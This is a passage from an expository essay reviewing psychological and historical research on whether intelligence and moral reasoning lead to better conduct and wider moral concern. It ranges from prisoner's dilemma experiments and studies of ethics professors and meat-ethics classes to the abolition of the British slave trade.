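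Another objection to that reply, which Rest and colleagues list among the main challenges to Kohlberg, is that the stages may just measure political ideology. In 1983 Nicholas Emler and colleagues asked conservative students to retake the test as a left-wing radical would, and their scores rose. The students could evidently recognise the "higher" answers but hadn't chosen them when answering as themselves. A clever person who understands several political outlooks can also recognise those answers without agreeing with them, so a high score is better evidence of understanding moral arguments than of accepting them.

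Rest and colleagues also say that work in Kohlberg's tradition is most useful for questions about laws and institutions, and less useful for everyday matters such as being kind to friends. So someone might score very well on the test and still treat the people close to them badly.

### Moral reasoning in young children

Children's moral problems are usually simpler than Heinz's, such as wanting sweets that belong to somebody else. In *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016) gave 129 German children aged six to eight an intelligence test that used only shapes, so that verbal ability wouldn't help. They also showed the children picture stories about stealing sweets, hiding someone's property, picking on someone and refusing to share. They asked whether each act was all right, why, and how the child would feel after doing it.

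Intelligence made no clear difference to what the children said. Its correlation with giving moral reasons, rather than reasons such as getting into trouble, ranged from −0.12 to 0.10 across the four stories. Its correlation with an overall score for moral motivation was 0.04. With this many children, the study could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.2, but a strong one is unlikely.

All 129 children said that every act was wrong, yet about a quarter said they would feel rather good or very good after hiding someone's property. The children differed in how much doing wrong would bother them, and intelligence did not predict this difference.

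Fair and Fasko object that reasoning about shapes is only one part of intelligence, and that interviewing some children at home and others at school may have affected their answers. They also say that information on reliability is missing, though Beißert and Hasselhorn report that two people who coded the same interviews agreed closely. The children's high average IQ, about 118, is a more important limit. Perhaps a child needs a certain amount of intelligence to understand such stories, and having more makes no difference.

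Fair and Fasko make more serious criticisms of the earlier research, which mostly found that gifted children reason better about morality. Researchers often treated "gifted" as meaning "intelligent" without measuring intelligence. In a Spanish study of 44 children, a professional of an unspecified kind decided who had high ability. Teachers often nominate children for gifted programmes, and Beißert and Hasselhorn point out that teachers tend to favour conscientious children from well-off families. If those children reason better about morality, the cause may be their conscientiousness or their parents.

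### Intelligence and moral values

Psychologists have also asked whether more intelligent people care more about moral values. Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, used a questionnaire about six values: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. They compared four models, which Dolan (2025) describes in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*. Intelligence might be unrelated to the values, strengthen all of them, strengthen care and equality but weaken the rest, or weaken all of them.

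The last model fitted the data best. In the first study, 463 British adults took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning about two weeks after the questionnaire. Those who scored one standard deviation higher (15 points on an ordinary IQ scale) rated care and equality 0.19 standard deviations lower, and the other four values 0.24 lower. Zakharin and Bates published their predictions before the second study and found almost the same figures, 0.18 and 0.25, among 857 adults. The effects are small but consistent. The results don't show whether intelligence weakens people's values, because people with weaker moral feelings may instead be drawn to abstract thinking.

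It does not follow that the more intelligent people behaved worse. Someone who can think of exceptions may rate "loyalty matters" 3 out of 5 where someone else rates it 5, and be just as loyal to her friends. Caring less about authority may also improve conduct, as when a nurse refuses an order to falsify records. General values predict behaviour only weakly. If a one-standard-deviation rise in intelligence lowers a value by 0.2 standard deviations, and the value has a typical correlation of 0.25 with behaviour, this route would change behaviour by only 0.05 standard deviations.

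Research on more than 15,000 Australians seems to contradict the British result. *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that more intelligent people were more likely to endorse benevolence and concern for everyone's welfare, and less likely to endorse tradition, conformity and security. But both results could be right if the Australian researchers scored each value relative to the person's own average, as researchers often do with this kind of survey. In the British studies, more intelligent people rated everything lower, but the difference was smallest for care and equality, so those values ranked slightly higher among their own priorities.

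### Sacrificing one person to save several

Utilitarians such as Sidgwick thought that careful reflection supports doing whatever produces the most good. If they are right, and intelligence helps people reach that conclusion, more intelligent people might be more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. The dual-process theory of Joshua Greene and colleagues also links judgments in favor of such sacrifices to deliberate reasoning.

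In *Bright mind, moral mind?* (2019), Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues tested this in two groups of Belgian students and a group of North Americans recruited online, 675 people in all. The students solved as many of 45 logic problems as they could in 12 minutes, and the online group took a short vocabulary test. Across the three studies, intelligence correlated at −0.02 with approving of the sacrifice, and the researchers calculated that the data favoured no relationship over the expected positive one by about 7 to 1. Intelligence was also unrelated to support for rules against doing harm.

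One of the student groups answered paired dilemmas, such as one about torturing someone to stop a bomb and another about torturing someone to stop him vandalising a bus stop. The pairing was meant to make people who simply didn't mind harm stand out, because a person who approves of both isn't weighing costs and benefits.

Some earlier studies had linked these verdicts to reflective thinking, but the puzzles they used measure both how well people can think and how willing they are to make the effort. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that willingness matters. People who like thinking may take longer to answer, which gives their horror at the act time to fade. The researchers' results cover only sacrifices of this kind, and they allow that intelligence might still be related to another part of utilitarianism, impartial concern for strangers.

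### Prejudice and social attitudes

The review *Does Lower Cognitive Ability Predict Greater Prejudice?* reports that people with lower cognitive ability are more prejudiced on average, and attributes this to their greater support for socially conservative attitudes. But the result depends on which groups researchers ask about. In 2016 Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford found that Americans with lower cognitive ability were more hostile to groups such as ethnic minorities, while those with higher ability were more hostile to groups such as Christian fundamentalists and big business. One can argue that hostility towards people for their ethnicity is worse than hostility towards them for their beliefs, but a correlation can't settle that moral question, so it doesn't show by itself that intelligence improves moral views.

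More intelligent people also tend to be socially liberal, and growing up in more educated, liberal homes can't be the whole explanation. In a 2024 study, Tobias Edwards and colleagues compared siblings, who share a home, in more than 300 families. They found that the more intelligent sibling tended to be more liberal and less authoritarian.

Experiences that siblings don't share could still matter, and university seems to be one that does. *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research by Joshua Isen and colleagues, who followed 2,769 young people from Minnesota. At 17, intelligence was unrelated to how traditional they were about matters such as obscenity, religious authority and strict parenting. By 29, those who had gone to college had become less traditional, and the most intelligent had changed most. Among those who never went, intelligence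 made no measurable difference to how their attitudes changed.

If intelligence alone led people to progressive views, it should have had some effect on those who didn't go to college. Students may have learned to question what they had grown up with, and the most intelligent may have done it best. Or the most intelligent may have been quickest to notice which opinions their professors respected. Isen's team considered both explanations. The second gives less credit to intelligence, because it would mean that a clever student's beliefs depend on where he studies. Students haven't always favored progressive views. In 1931, two years before Hitler took power, Nazi students won control of Germany's national student union.

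### Cooperation in repeated games

Experiments let researchers watch how people treat each other when money is at stake. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two students choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 48 points each, and if both defect, they get 25 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the other gets 12. Defecting therefore earns a student more in that round, whatever the partner does.

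After each round there was a 75% chance of playing another with the same partner, so pairs could expect to play four rounds. If your partner cooperates until you defect and then never cooperates again, you can expect 4 × 48, or 192 points, by always cooperating. If you always defect, you get 50 points in the first round, 2 more than by cooperating, but only 25 in each of the three remaining rounds. That gives you an expected total of 125 points, 67 fewer than if you always cooperate.

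The researchers measured the students' intelligence, then put higher and lower scorers in separate sessions without telling them why. The two groups cooperated about equally at first. By the end, cooperation had reached 80 to 90% in the high-scoring sessions but remained at about 40% in the others.

The gap grew out of small lapses. Lower-scoring students were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 extra points but lost them their partner's cooperation. Proto and colleagues compare this with a known error in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it at the right moment. In mixed sessions, cooperation rose among both higher and lower scorers. Students of the same ability earned about 3 points less per round in low-scoring sessions than in mixed ones.

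Several results count against the idea that higher scorers cooperated more because they were kinder. When there was only a 50% chance of another round, cooperation stayed low in both groups, except in one unusual session. Cooperating then gains 21 points with a willing partner and loses 13 with one who always defects, so it is worthwhile only if you think at least 38% of partners are willing. With a 75% chance of another round, 16% is enough. A kind person would have no reason to treat people worse because the game was likely to end sooner. The two groups also differed little in games where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain. Their answers didn't differ either when the researchers asked whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. The higher scorers were, if anything, quicker to punish a partner who defected.

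So the more intelligent groups probably cooperated because they kept their long-term interests in view. Their partners still benefited, and a society of people who see that cheating is against their interests would be a pleasant place to live, at least as long as that remains true. The third wallet finder in the example of Hume's theory stopped being honest when she became better at avoiding fines.

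Foresight doesn't fully explain why more intelligent people cooperate more. Proto and colleagues cite an experiment by Stephen Burks and colleagues in which trainee truck drivers played a game once. One person sent money to another, who could return some of it. Those with higher IQs sent more, and they also returned more when a partner had been generous to them, though they could have kept the money without any penalty. This looks like a sense of fairness, or at least a habit of returning favours that persists when people no longer benefit from it.

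Intelligence can also hinder cooperation. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players in a prisoner's dilemma how intelligent their partners were. Cooperation fell because the more intelligent players put less trust in partners they knew were less intelligent.

### Giving, voting and trust

Laboratory games involve small sums and strangers, so the Swedish economists Elinder and Erixson (2025) looked at what people do in ordinary life. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, they studied records of 1.2 million Swedes, nearly all of them men who had taken intelligence tests in their late teens when they enlisted in the armed forces. According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), a rise of one standard deviation in intelligence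 was associated with a 40% higher chance of giving to charity, a 31% higher chance of voting and a 14% higher chance of owning an environmentally friendly car. These increases are relative, so if 10% of one group gave to charity, a 40% increase would mean that 14% of the other group gave.

Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, reports that researchers accounted for other causes by comparing 5,786 pairs of male twins who had grown up in the same homes. About half of the association between intelligence and these behaviors remained, and the twin with the higher intelligence score was more likely to give and to vote. Education explained part of the link, but income did not, so the more intelligent men weren't generous just because they could afford it. In a smaller survey, men with higher scores also described themselves as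 more altruistic, which fits poorly with the idea that intelligence weakens concern for others.

This is the best evidence that intelligence goes with better conduct, because it comes from official records of what people did, but it covers a narrow range of good deeds. The tax agency recorded only gifts above a certain size to approved charities, so the data leave out informal help such as sitting with a sick neighbour. Choosing a charity and following a European Parliament election also take some interest in distant affairs, which intelligent people may have for reasons other than goodwill.

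More intelligent people also tend to be more trusting. *What Childhood Leaves Behind* (2026) confirms this in a British sample of 24,140 people. PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting* reports that the link was only about half as strong among those with a disadvantaged childhood. The University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* suggests that people in harsher surroundings have fewer chances to learn that trusting others is beneficial. If so, intelligent people's trust partly reflects what they have learned about how those around them behave. Trusting people is also different from deserving their trust, since people can trust someone who is deceiving them, as Barry Minkow's parishioners did when he defrauded them.

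### Crime and honesty

People with lower intelligence scores are more likely to have criminal convictions. In 2012 Thomas Frisell and colleagues published a study of about 700,000 Swedish men that compared their test scores at enlistment with their later convictions for violent crime. The association was moderate, and it shrank by about half when they compared full brothers. So something that brothers share, such as genes, parents or neighbourhood, seems to explain much but not all of it.

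In 1988, Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva tested whether known offenders score lower on intelligence tests only because clever ones avoid getting caught. They asked young New Zealanders about offences the police didn't know of. Those who had escaped detection scored about as low as those who hadn't, and both groups scored below their law-abiding peers. This answers the question for teenage delinquency, but not for frauds like Minkow's, which take some ability and which teenagers seldom have the chance to commit. Intelligence may keep people out of trouble by helping them at school, or by making the likely consequences vivid, without making them care more about victims.

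In 1941 the writer Wiggam claimed that "as man evolves in intelligence the higher he becomes in moral character". He relied partly on tests of lying, cheating and stealing among more than 10,000 schoolchildren, in which the more intelligent children were more honest. Fair and Fasko point out that he gave no evidence that the tests were reliable. Children who know the answers also have less need to cheat. Wiggam himself thought that brilliant children behaved well because they could see that doing so would probably have the best consequences, which describes prudence more than moral character.

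Bradley Ruffle and Yossef Tobol measured honesty with a task in which knowing the right answers gave no advantage. They asked 427 Israeli soldiers to roll a die in private and report the result, and let them leave the base half an hour earlier for each point reported. Honest reports would average 3.5. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance assessment still reported more honestly on average. Their honesty is harder to explain by fear of punishment, though some may have worried that reporting a six would look suspicious.

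### The Nuremberg defendants

Intelligence doesn't guarantee decency, even if intelligent people behave somewhat better on average. While the leading Nazis awaited trial at Nuremberg in 1945, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave 21 of them an intelligence test. Their average score was 128, higher than about 97% of people. Hermann Göring, who had been Hitler's deputy, scored 138, and Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who ran the occupied Netherlands while the Nazis deported most of the country's Jews, scored 141. The banker Hjalmar Schacht, one of three defendants the court acquitted, scored highest, at 143. Julius Streicher, the publisher of a violently antisemitic newspaper, scored lowest, at 106, which was still above average.

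One such man is enough to refute the claim that high intelligence, in the narrow sense, always brings good conduct. We can't tell from the scores which of the four steps failed. Some of these men may have believed they were doing right, while others may have known better but cared more about their careers. The scores also aren't evidence that intelligence makes people worse, because Gilbert tested men who had risen to the top of a modern state, which usually takes ability whatever the state is doing. Many of the Germans who plotted against Hitler were also senior officers and officials, and they might have had similar scores.

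## Does moral argument change conduct and widen concern?

Comparing people by intelligence is an indirect way to test whether moral reasoning improves conduct, because intelligent people may seldom think about right and wrong. Researchers have tested this more directly by studying people who reason about ethics for a living, and by teaching students an argument about eating meat and then checking what they bought for lunch. Historians and philosophers ask a similar question about whole societies, some of which have given up practices that most of their members once accepted, such as the slave trade.

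### How well moral judgement predicts conduct

*Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), by the psychologist Augusto Blasi, reviewed the early research. Blasi contrasted the view that needs and impulses drive moral conduct with the view that people act well because they understand what is right. Most of the studies reported some link between reasoning and conduct. For example, 10 of 15 studies of juvenile delinquents found that they reasoned at a lower stage than other young people.

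Later estimates suggest the link is modest. *Moral Development and Recidivism* (Van Vugt, Gibbs and colleagues, 2011) combined 19 studies of 15,992 offenders and found that those with more mature moral development were less likely to reoffend. The correlation was 0.20 for how they thought about moral questions and 0.11 for their moral emotions. If half of all offenders reoffend, a correlation of 0.20 corresponds roughly to 60% of the less mature half reoffending and 40% of the more mature half. That difference would matter to victims, but mature thinking may not cause it.

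Ding, Shao and colleagues (2018), in *How Can Prosocial Behavior Be Motivated?*, tested how 264 Chinese students judged arguments for and against their own opinion. The students then recalled a good deed and rated how moved they felt. Once the study seemed to be over, the researchers asked how many minutes they would give to another survey without pay. The time students offered correlated with their test scores at 0.27 among men and 0.29 among women. It correlated with how moved they felt at 0.22 among men and 0.35 among women. Both measures predicted helpfulness, but neither predicted it very well. Ding and colleagues also cite an older study in which 97% of people said they had the environment in mind, but only 2% picked up litter lying near a bin moments later.

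Perhaps people act on their moral judgements only when being a moral person matters to how they see themselves. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, combined the research on this idea and found that such people behave somewhat better. But measures of moral identity predicted conduct no better than other psychological measures.

### Ethics professors

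If moral reasoning improves conduct, people who do a lot of it, and do it well, should behave better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, set out four possibilities:

- Moral reflection reveals truths and improves conduct, so ethicists should behave better and live up to their opinions more than other people do.
- Reflection changes neither opinions nor conduct.
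- Reflection mostly produces excuses. Ethicists' opinions should then match their conduct closely, because they have adjusted the opinions. If the excuses also free them to do things they would otherwise avoid, they should behave worse.
- Reflection reveals truths but leaves conduct as it was.

Researchers surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors of other subjects in five American states. They also sent each professor up to three emails that seemed to come from students, and counted the replies.

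| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Think that regularly eating the meat of mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Say they never eat it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Share of income given to charity, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Emails answered, out of three | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The three groups averaged 4.4, 4.3 and 4.5 on a combined count of seven kinds of conduct, including voting, giving blood and keeping in touch with one's mother. In earlier studies, the same researchers found that environmental ethicists left less rubbish behind at conferences, but that ethics books went missing from libraries more often than other philosophy books.

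The results for meat look most like the fourth possibility. Schwitzgebel illustrates it in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2013) with an ethicist who reads Peter Singer's case against eating meat, accepts it, teaches it and keeps eating meat. But ethicists were twice as likely as professors outside philosophy to say they never ate mammals, so some of them may have acted on the argument. These answers aren't very reliable. Among people who said they ate mammal meat once a week, 21% had eaten it the evening before, when we would expect at most 14%.

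The results for charity count against the idea that ethicists mainly use moral reasoning to excuse their own conduct. Ethicists set a higher standard for how much a typical professor should give, and the correlation between their opinions and their own giving was weaker (0.33) than it was for professors outside philosophy (0.62). If ethicists were adjusting their principles to fit their conduct, the two would have matched more closely. Ethicists also behaved no worse than their colleagues overall.

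Other researchers repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. On nearly every issue, ethicists again behaved no better than other professors, but this time they both disapproved more strongly of eating meat and reported eating less of it. A survey of professors in China also found few differences.

These comparisons assume that ethicists would have behaved much like their colleagues if they had studied something else. That may be false, since people who worry about their own failings might be drawn to ethics. Schwitzgebel also suggests that most people try to behave about as well as those around them. An ethicist who decides that eating meat is wrong still has lunch with likeable colleagues who eat it. Another philosopher, Eddy Nahmias, proposed that whatever effect philosophy has on professors' conduct came while they were students.

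### Teaching students about meat

Nahmias's suggestion makes students a better group to test. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) looked for research on how ethics classes affect conduct and found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two usable studies of charitable giving. Together, the four studies suggested no overall effect.

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports a controlled study of 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article arguing that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch a short film. The others did the same with an article on giving to charity. Before the study, Singer and Cokelet expected the students who read about meat to buy less of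 it, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

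Before the class, the odds that one of these purchases contained meat were 51.6 to 48.4, or 1.07. Afterwards they were 45.3 to 54.7, or 0.83. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.78. Judging by the receipts, only one student turned vegetarian, so most of the drop came from many students eating slightly less meat.

Some of the study's results did not support Singer and Cokelet. The researchers sent students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant with good vegan dishes. Only about a third of the students used them, and in both groups just 10% of those students chose something vegetarian. The article on charity may have backfired, because the students who read it were less inclined than the others to say they would avoid spending a lot on luxuries.

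A second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), addressed some doubts about the first. In the first study, vegetarian teaching assistants led all the meat discussions, and some students had watched the film. In the second, most of the assistants ate meat, and only half of the discussion groups saw the film. The share of purchases that contained meat fell from 30% to 23% among the 113 students with receipts, and barely changed among 226 students who weren't taking the classes. It fell from 30% to 21% in the groups that saw the film and from 30% to 25% in the groups that didn't, though the second drop was only just statistically significant. Students whose teaching assistants ate meat cut down about as much as those taught by vegetarians.

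How long such changes last is uncertain. In both studies the effect lasted at least several weeks. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe an experiment with 215 students in ten economics classes at another Californian college. Half the classes heard about meat's effects on the climate and on health, and the other half about economic inequality. In the first group, the share of lunches and dinners containing meat fell from 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to about its earlier level by the end of the academic year. The share stayed roughly constant in the other group.

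These studies are good evidence that a class built around an argument can change what people do, but it is less clear that the argument itself causes the change. In the first study, students' opinions about meat had a correlation of only −0.13 with how much of it they bought afterwards. Some may have copied their classmates. In the second study, when researchers invited students to pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, the share who did so ranged from 5% to 79% across discussion groups. In one class, a student announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest. But reading and discussion shifted opinions as much without the film as with it, which suggests that upsetting pictures were not the main cause. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, likewise conclude that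 philosophy classes change students' opinions by making them rely less on intuition.

### Arguing for what one already wants

Skill at argument can also help people do what they wanted to do anyway. In *motivated reasoning*, a person judges arguments partly by whether she likes their conclusions. The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues asked people to divide a pleasant task and a dull one between themselves and a stranger, and gave them a coin to toss if they wanted to be fair. About nine in ten of those who tossed it ended up with the pleasant task, compared with the half or so expected from a fair coin. Some must have ignored the result or found a reason to toss again.

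Excuses are also associated with more serious wrongdoing. *Moral disengagement and crime in adult prison population* reports a correlation of 0.26 between crime and the habit of explaining away one's responsibility. Barry Minkow had this habit, telling himself that he would pay back what he stole.

Better reasoners might be better at defending what they already believe. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave Americans a table of figures about gun control, and found that those who were good with numbers were more likely to interpret it correctly when it supported their politics. But attempts to repeat that result have had mixed success, and ethicists, who are as practised at moral argument as anyone, don't seem to behave worse than other people.

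*Moral licensing* is another way that good reasons can lead to bad conduct. People who have just done something good sometimes feel freer to do something bad. In a 2001 experiment by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller, people who were first given the chance to reject sexist statements were more willing to say that a job would suit a man better. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, discuss the idea that people keep a rough balance between feeling good about themselves and the sacrifices that doing good requires. They combined 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Later researchers calculated that much of this effect, and perhaps all of it, could be due to failed studies going unpublished. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, report that experiments have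 found both licensing and the opposite pattern, in which one good deed leads to another.

If licensing is real, making a good moral argument could itself count as the good deed that leaves people feeling free to do less. A lecturer who has spent an hour urging students to give to famine relief may feel that she has done her share. This might help explain the ethicists' ordinary levels of giving, but nobody has shown that it does.

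### Singer's expanding circle

Argument could have a larger effect on societies than on the people who do the arguing. Singer made a case for this in *The Expanding Circle* (1981):

1. People who live in a group have to justify their conduct to each other.
2. "It suits me" persuades nobody else, so they offer reasons that other members can accept.
3. A reason of that kind applies to anyone in the same position, including the speaker on a day when it costs him something.
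4. So within the group, nobody's interests count for more just because they are his.
5. Someone can then ask why the interests of people outside the group should count for less. Unless there is a relevant difference, they shouldn't.

Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because someone who takes the first step may travel further than he intended. Suppose a hunter claims the largest share of an antelope because he tracked it. When his cousin tracks one the next week, the hunter has to accept a smaller share or admit that he never believed in the rule. A few years later, a man from another valley tracks an antelope alongside them and asks for the largest share. The hunter never meant to give anything to foreigners, but the reason he gave applies to them too. Singer thinks reasoning eventually leads to equal consideration for every creature that can suffer.

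The claim that moral argument widens concern is weakest at the step from group members to outsiders. People only have to justify their conduct to those who can demand a justification. Citizens of ancient Athens could carefully justify their laws to each other without ever having to justify them to their slaves. People are also good at finding differences that seem to excuse unequal treatment. And they can become consistent by narrowing their concern as well as by widening it. Someone who decides that there is no important difference between pigs and dogs can stop eating pigs or start eating dogs.

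A moral realist can explain why people would choose to widen their concern rather than narrow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may believe they should relieve the suffering of distant strangers partly because they have grasped that pointless suffering is bad. This explanation works only if there is such a moral truth to grasp. Otherwise, something else must lead people to widen their concern, such as sympathy for whoever is suffering.

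### Concern for outsiders and the sense of safety

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), argue that people's moral concern now extends further than evolution would lead us to expect. If morality evolved because it helped groups hold together and compete, we would expect people to be loyal to their own group and to consider outsiders only when that is useful. Yet many now think that strangers who will never return a favour have human rights, and that tormenting animals is wrong. Trade might explain some of the concern for foreigners, but it doesn't explain the concern for animals.

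Buchanan and Powell argue that people's hostility to outsiders depends on their circumstances. Some water fleas grow a protective helmet only when they detect a predator. Outsiders could infect early humans, take their food or kill them, so selection may similarly have favoured people who became hostile at signs of such danger and relaxed when there were none. People who feel safe are freer to question their group's rules and listen to those the rules harm.

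If this is right, concern can shrink again when people feel threatened, whether or not the threat is real. Nazi propaganda compared Jews to rats and blamed them for spreading disease, and Rwandan broadcasters called Tutsis cockroaches before and during the 1994 genocide. Both groups of propagandists described fellow citizens as the kind of danger that Buchanan and Powell think people evolved to fear.

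The theory explains these reversals better than Singer's escalator does, since his argument gives no reason for anyone to come back down. But the theory is harder to test as an account of progress. Safety isn't enough, because many slave owners lived in great comfort and remained slave owners. Buchanan and Powell accept this and think that people also need suitable institutions and the habit of criticising their own norms. Each added condition makes it harder to tell which one caused the progress.

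### Practice and feeling

Philip Kitcher, who traces morality back to fragile alliances among our apelike ancestors, gives solitary reasoning a smaller role. He sees morality as a set of tools for living together, and says people improve it by solving problems that the old rules left or created. He thinks they do this best when everyone affected takes part in the discussion, knows the facts and tries to understand the others' point of view.

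One of Kitcher's examples is John Woolman, a Quaker in colonial New Jersey. In the 1740s Woolman's employer sold an enslaved woman and told him to write the bill of sale. Woolman felt uneasy and wrote it anyway, but said he thought keeping slaves was inconsistent with Christianity. Later he refused to write such documents, and he spent years visiting Quaker slave owners to persuade them to free the people they held. Kitcher points out that Woolman already knew what slavery was, so the change seems to have been in how he responded to it rather than the discovery of a new fact. That seems fair, though Woolman objected to an inconsistency, which is the kind of thing people find by reasoning.

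Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell argue in *A Better Ape* (2022) that moral emotions, norms and reasoning evolved together and still work together. They think much moral reasoning consists of people pointing out to each other that they are treating similar cases differently, and that it works best when people have feelings about both cases. A father who has always condemned gay men may dismiss the argument that they harm nobody. But if his son comes out as gay, the father has to reconcile his opinion with his love for his son.

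Kumar and other colleagues have used such cases to explain why Americans' attitudes to gay people changed so quickly. Gay people are born into every kind of family, so when many of them came out, many other people learned that someone they already loved was gay. People can go through life without a close friend of another race or class, and prejudice against those groups has been slower to fade. People don't discover in this way that they already love a farmed animal, which may be one reason why some accept the argument against factory farming without becoming vegetarian.

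### Arguments that win over a population

Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues proposed in 2019 that public opinion depends on which kinds of argument support each side. Nearly everyone accepts harm and unfairness as reasons against something. Conservatives also tend to accept appeals to loyalty, authority and purity, while liberals give these less weight. So an argument about harm can persuade anyone, unlike one about purity, which mostly persuades conservatives.

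In a simplified version of their model, 100 liberals and 100 conservatives are evenly divided over a reform. The arguments for it concern harm and fairness, and the arguments against it concern purity and authority. In each round, everyone talks to one person at random and changes sides if they hear an argument for the opposite view that is of a kind they accept.

| Supporters of the reform | Liberals | Conservatives |
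|---|---:|---:|
| At the start | 50 | 50 |
| After one round | 75 | 50 |
| After two rounds | 91 | 63 |
| After three rounds | 98 | 77 |

In the first round, half of the 50 liberals who oppose the reform meet a supporter and change sides, and no liberal changes back. Among conservatives, 25 people change sides in each direction, so the number of conservative supporters stays the same. Now 125 of the 200 people support the reform, so conservatives hear arguments for it more often than arguments against it, and they start to shift toward supporting it too, even though their values haven't changed.

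To test the theory, Strimling's group asked people which kinds of argument applied to each side of many moral issues and compared the answers with 44 years of American polling. As the theory predicted, the side to which arguments about harm and fairness applied more was more popular among liberals and gained ground among both liberals and conservatives. It gained faster when its advantage in those arguments was bigger. Support for same-sex marriage, for example, rose from about one American in nine in 1988 to about two-thirds in 2018. Opinion on abortion, where both sides can appeal to harm and to rights, has moved much less.

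This is an impressive fit, but the researchers collected the ratings after most of the changes had happened. People may now find it easy to think of harm and fairness arguments for same-sex marriage because that side won. In a follow-up published in 2021, the group found that people in the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil, and liberals and conservatives, largely agreed about which arguments apply to which opinions. So the ratings don't just reflect the raters' politics, but they could still reflect the period, since all the raters were alive at the same time. Forecasting is a better test, and in 2022 the group published a forecasting test for changes between 2018 and 2020. Opinion broadly moved as the group expected, although the pandemic forced the pollsters to change how they questioned people, which makes the two years hard to compare.

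Opinion on the death penalty is harder for the theory to explain. In Gallup's polls, American support for it rose from 42% in 1966 to 80% in 1994 and then fell to little more than half. If one side had a lasting advantage in arguments, opinion should have moved in only one direction. Violent crime rose and fell over roughly the same period, which fits Buchanan and Powell's idea that people become harsher when they feel threatened.

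The model can also be right even if intelligence does not explain why opinions change, because it requires people only to recognise a kind of argument they already accept, not to reason well. The popularity of harm and fairness arguments also does not show that the opinions they support are correct.

### The end of the British slave trade

Britain was the leading slave-trading nation when its Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and it abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. The campaign against the trade and slavery is a good test of these theories because historians know a lot about who argued what, and when.

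Thomas Clarkson's story is the best evidence that moral argument can change conduct. In 1785 the University of Cambridge set a Latin essay on whether it is right to enslave people against their will. Clarkson entered because he wanted the prize, and he won. On the way to London he couldn't stop thinking about what he had written. He got off his horse, sat down by the road and concluded that if the essay was true, somebody ought to end the trade. He spent much of the next 60 years trying to. But he had also been reading accounts of how traders treated their captives, which he said kept him awake at night.

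The argument was also old. Quakers in Pennsylvania had appealed to the golden rule in a protest against slavery in 1688, and for most of a century hardly anyone outside their community took notice. Defenders of the slave trade had arguments too. For example, traders who profited from it argued that it rescued captives whom African kings would otherwise have killed.

Sympathy helps explain why the argument spread when it did. Clarkson's committee printed a diagram of a slave ship, the *Brookes*, with 482 people packed in rows. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published his life story in 1789 and toured the country with it. By Clarkson's estimate, some 300,000 people gave up sugar grown by slaves. In 1792 about 390,000 people, most of whom could not vote, signed petitions against the trade. The Commons agreed that year to end the trade gradually, but the Lords delayed. Then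 Britain went to war with revolutionary France, reform began to look dangerous, and the popular campaign collapsed for about a decade.

Enslaved people themselves forced France to act against slavery in its colonies. In 1791 they revolted in Saint-Domingue, the world's richest sugar colony. French officials there offered them freedom in 1793 to win their support against invaders, and the government in Paris abolished slavery throughout its colonies the next year. In 1802 Napoleon sent troops to restore slavery. The troops succeeded in Guadeloupe, where slavery lasted until 1848, but in Saint-Domingue the former slaves defeated them and founded Haiti. The arguments against slavery were equally good in both colonies, so the difference in outcome had more to do with armed strength.

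Revolt and argument seem to have worked together to end British slavery. A large uprising in Jamaica in 1760 did nothing to end it. Another began there at the end of 1831. Perhaps 60,000 people took part, and this time many people in Britain sided with the rebels. Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act within two years.

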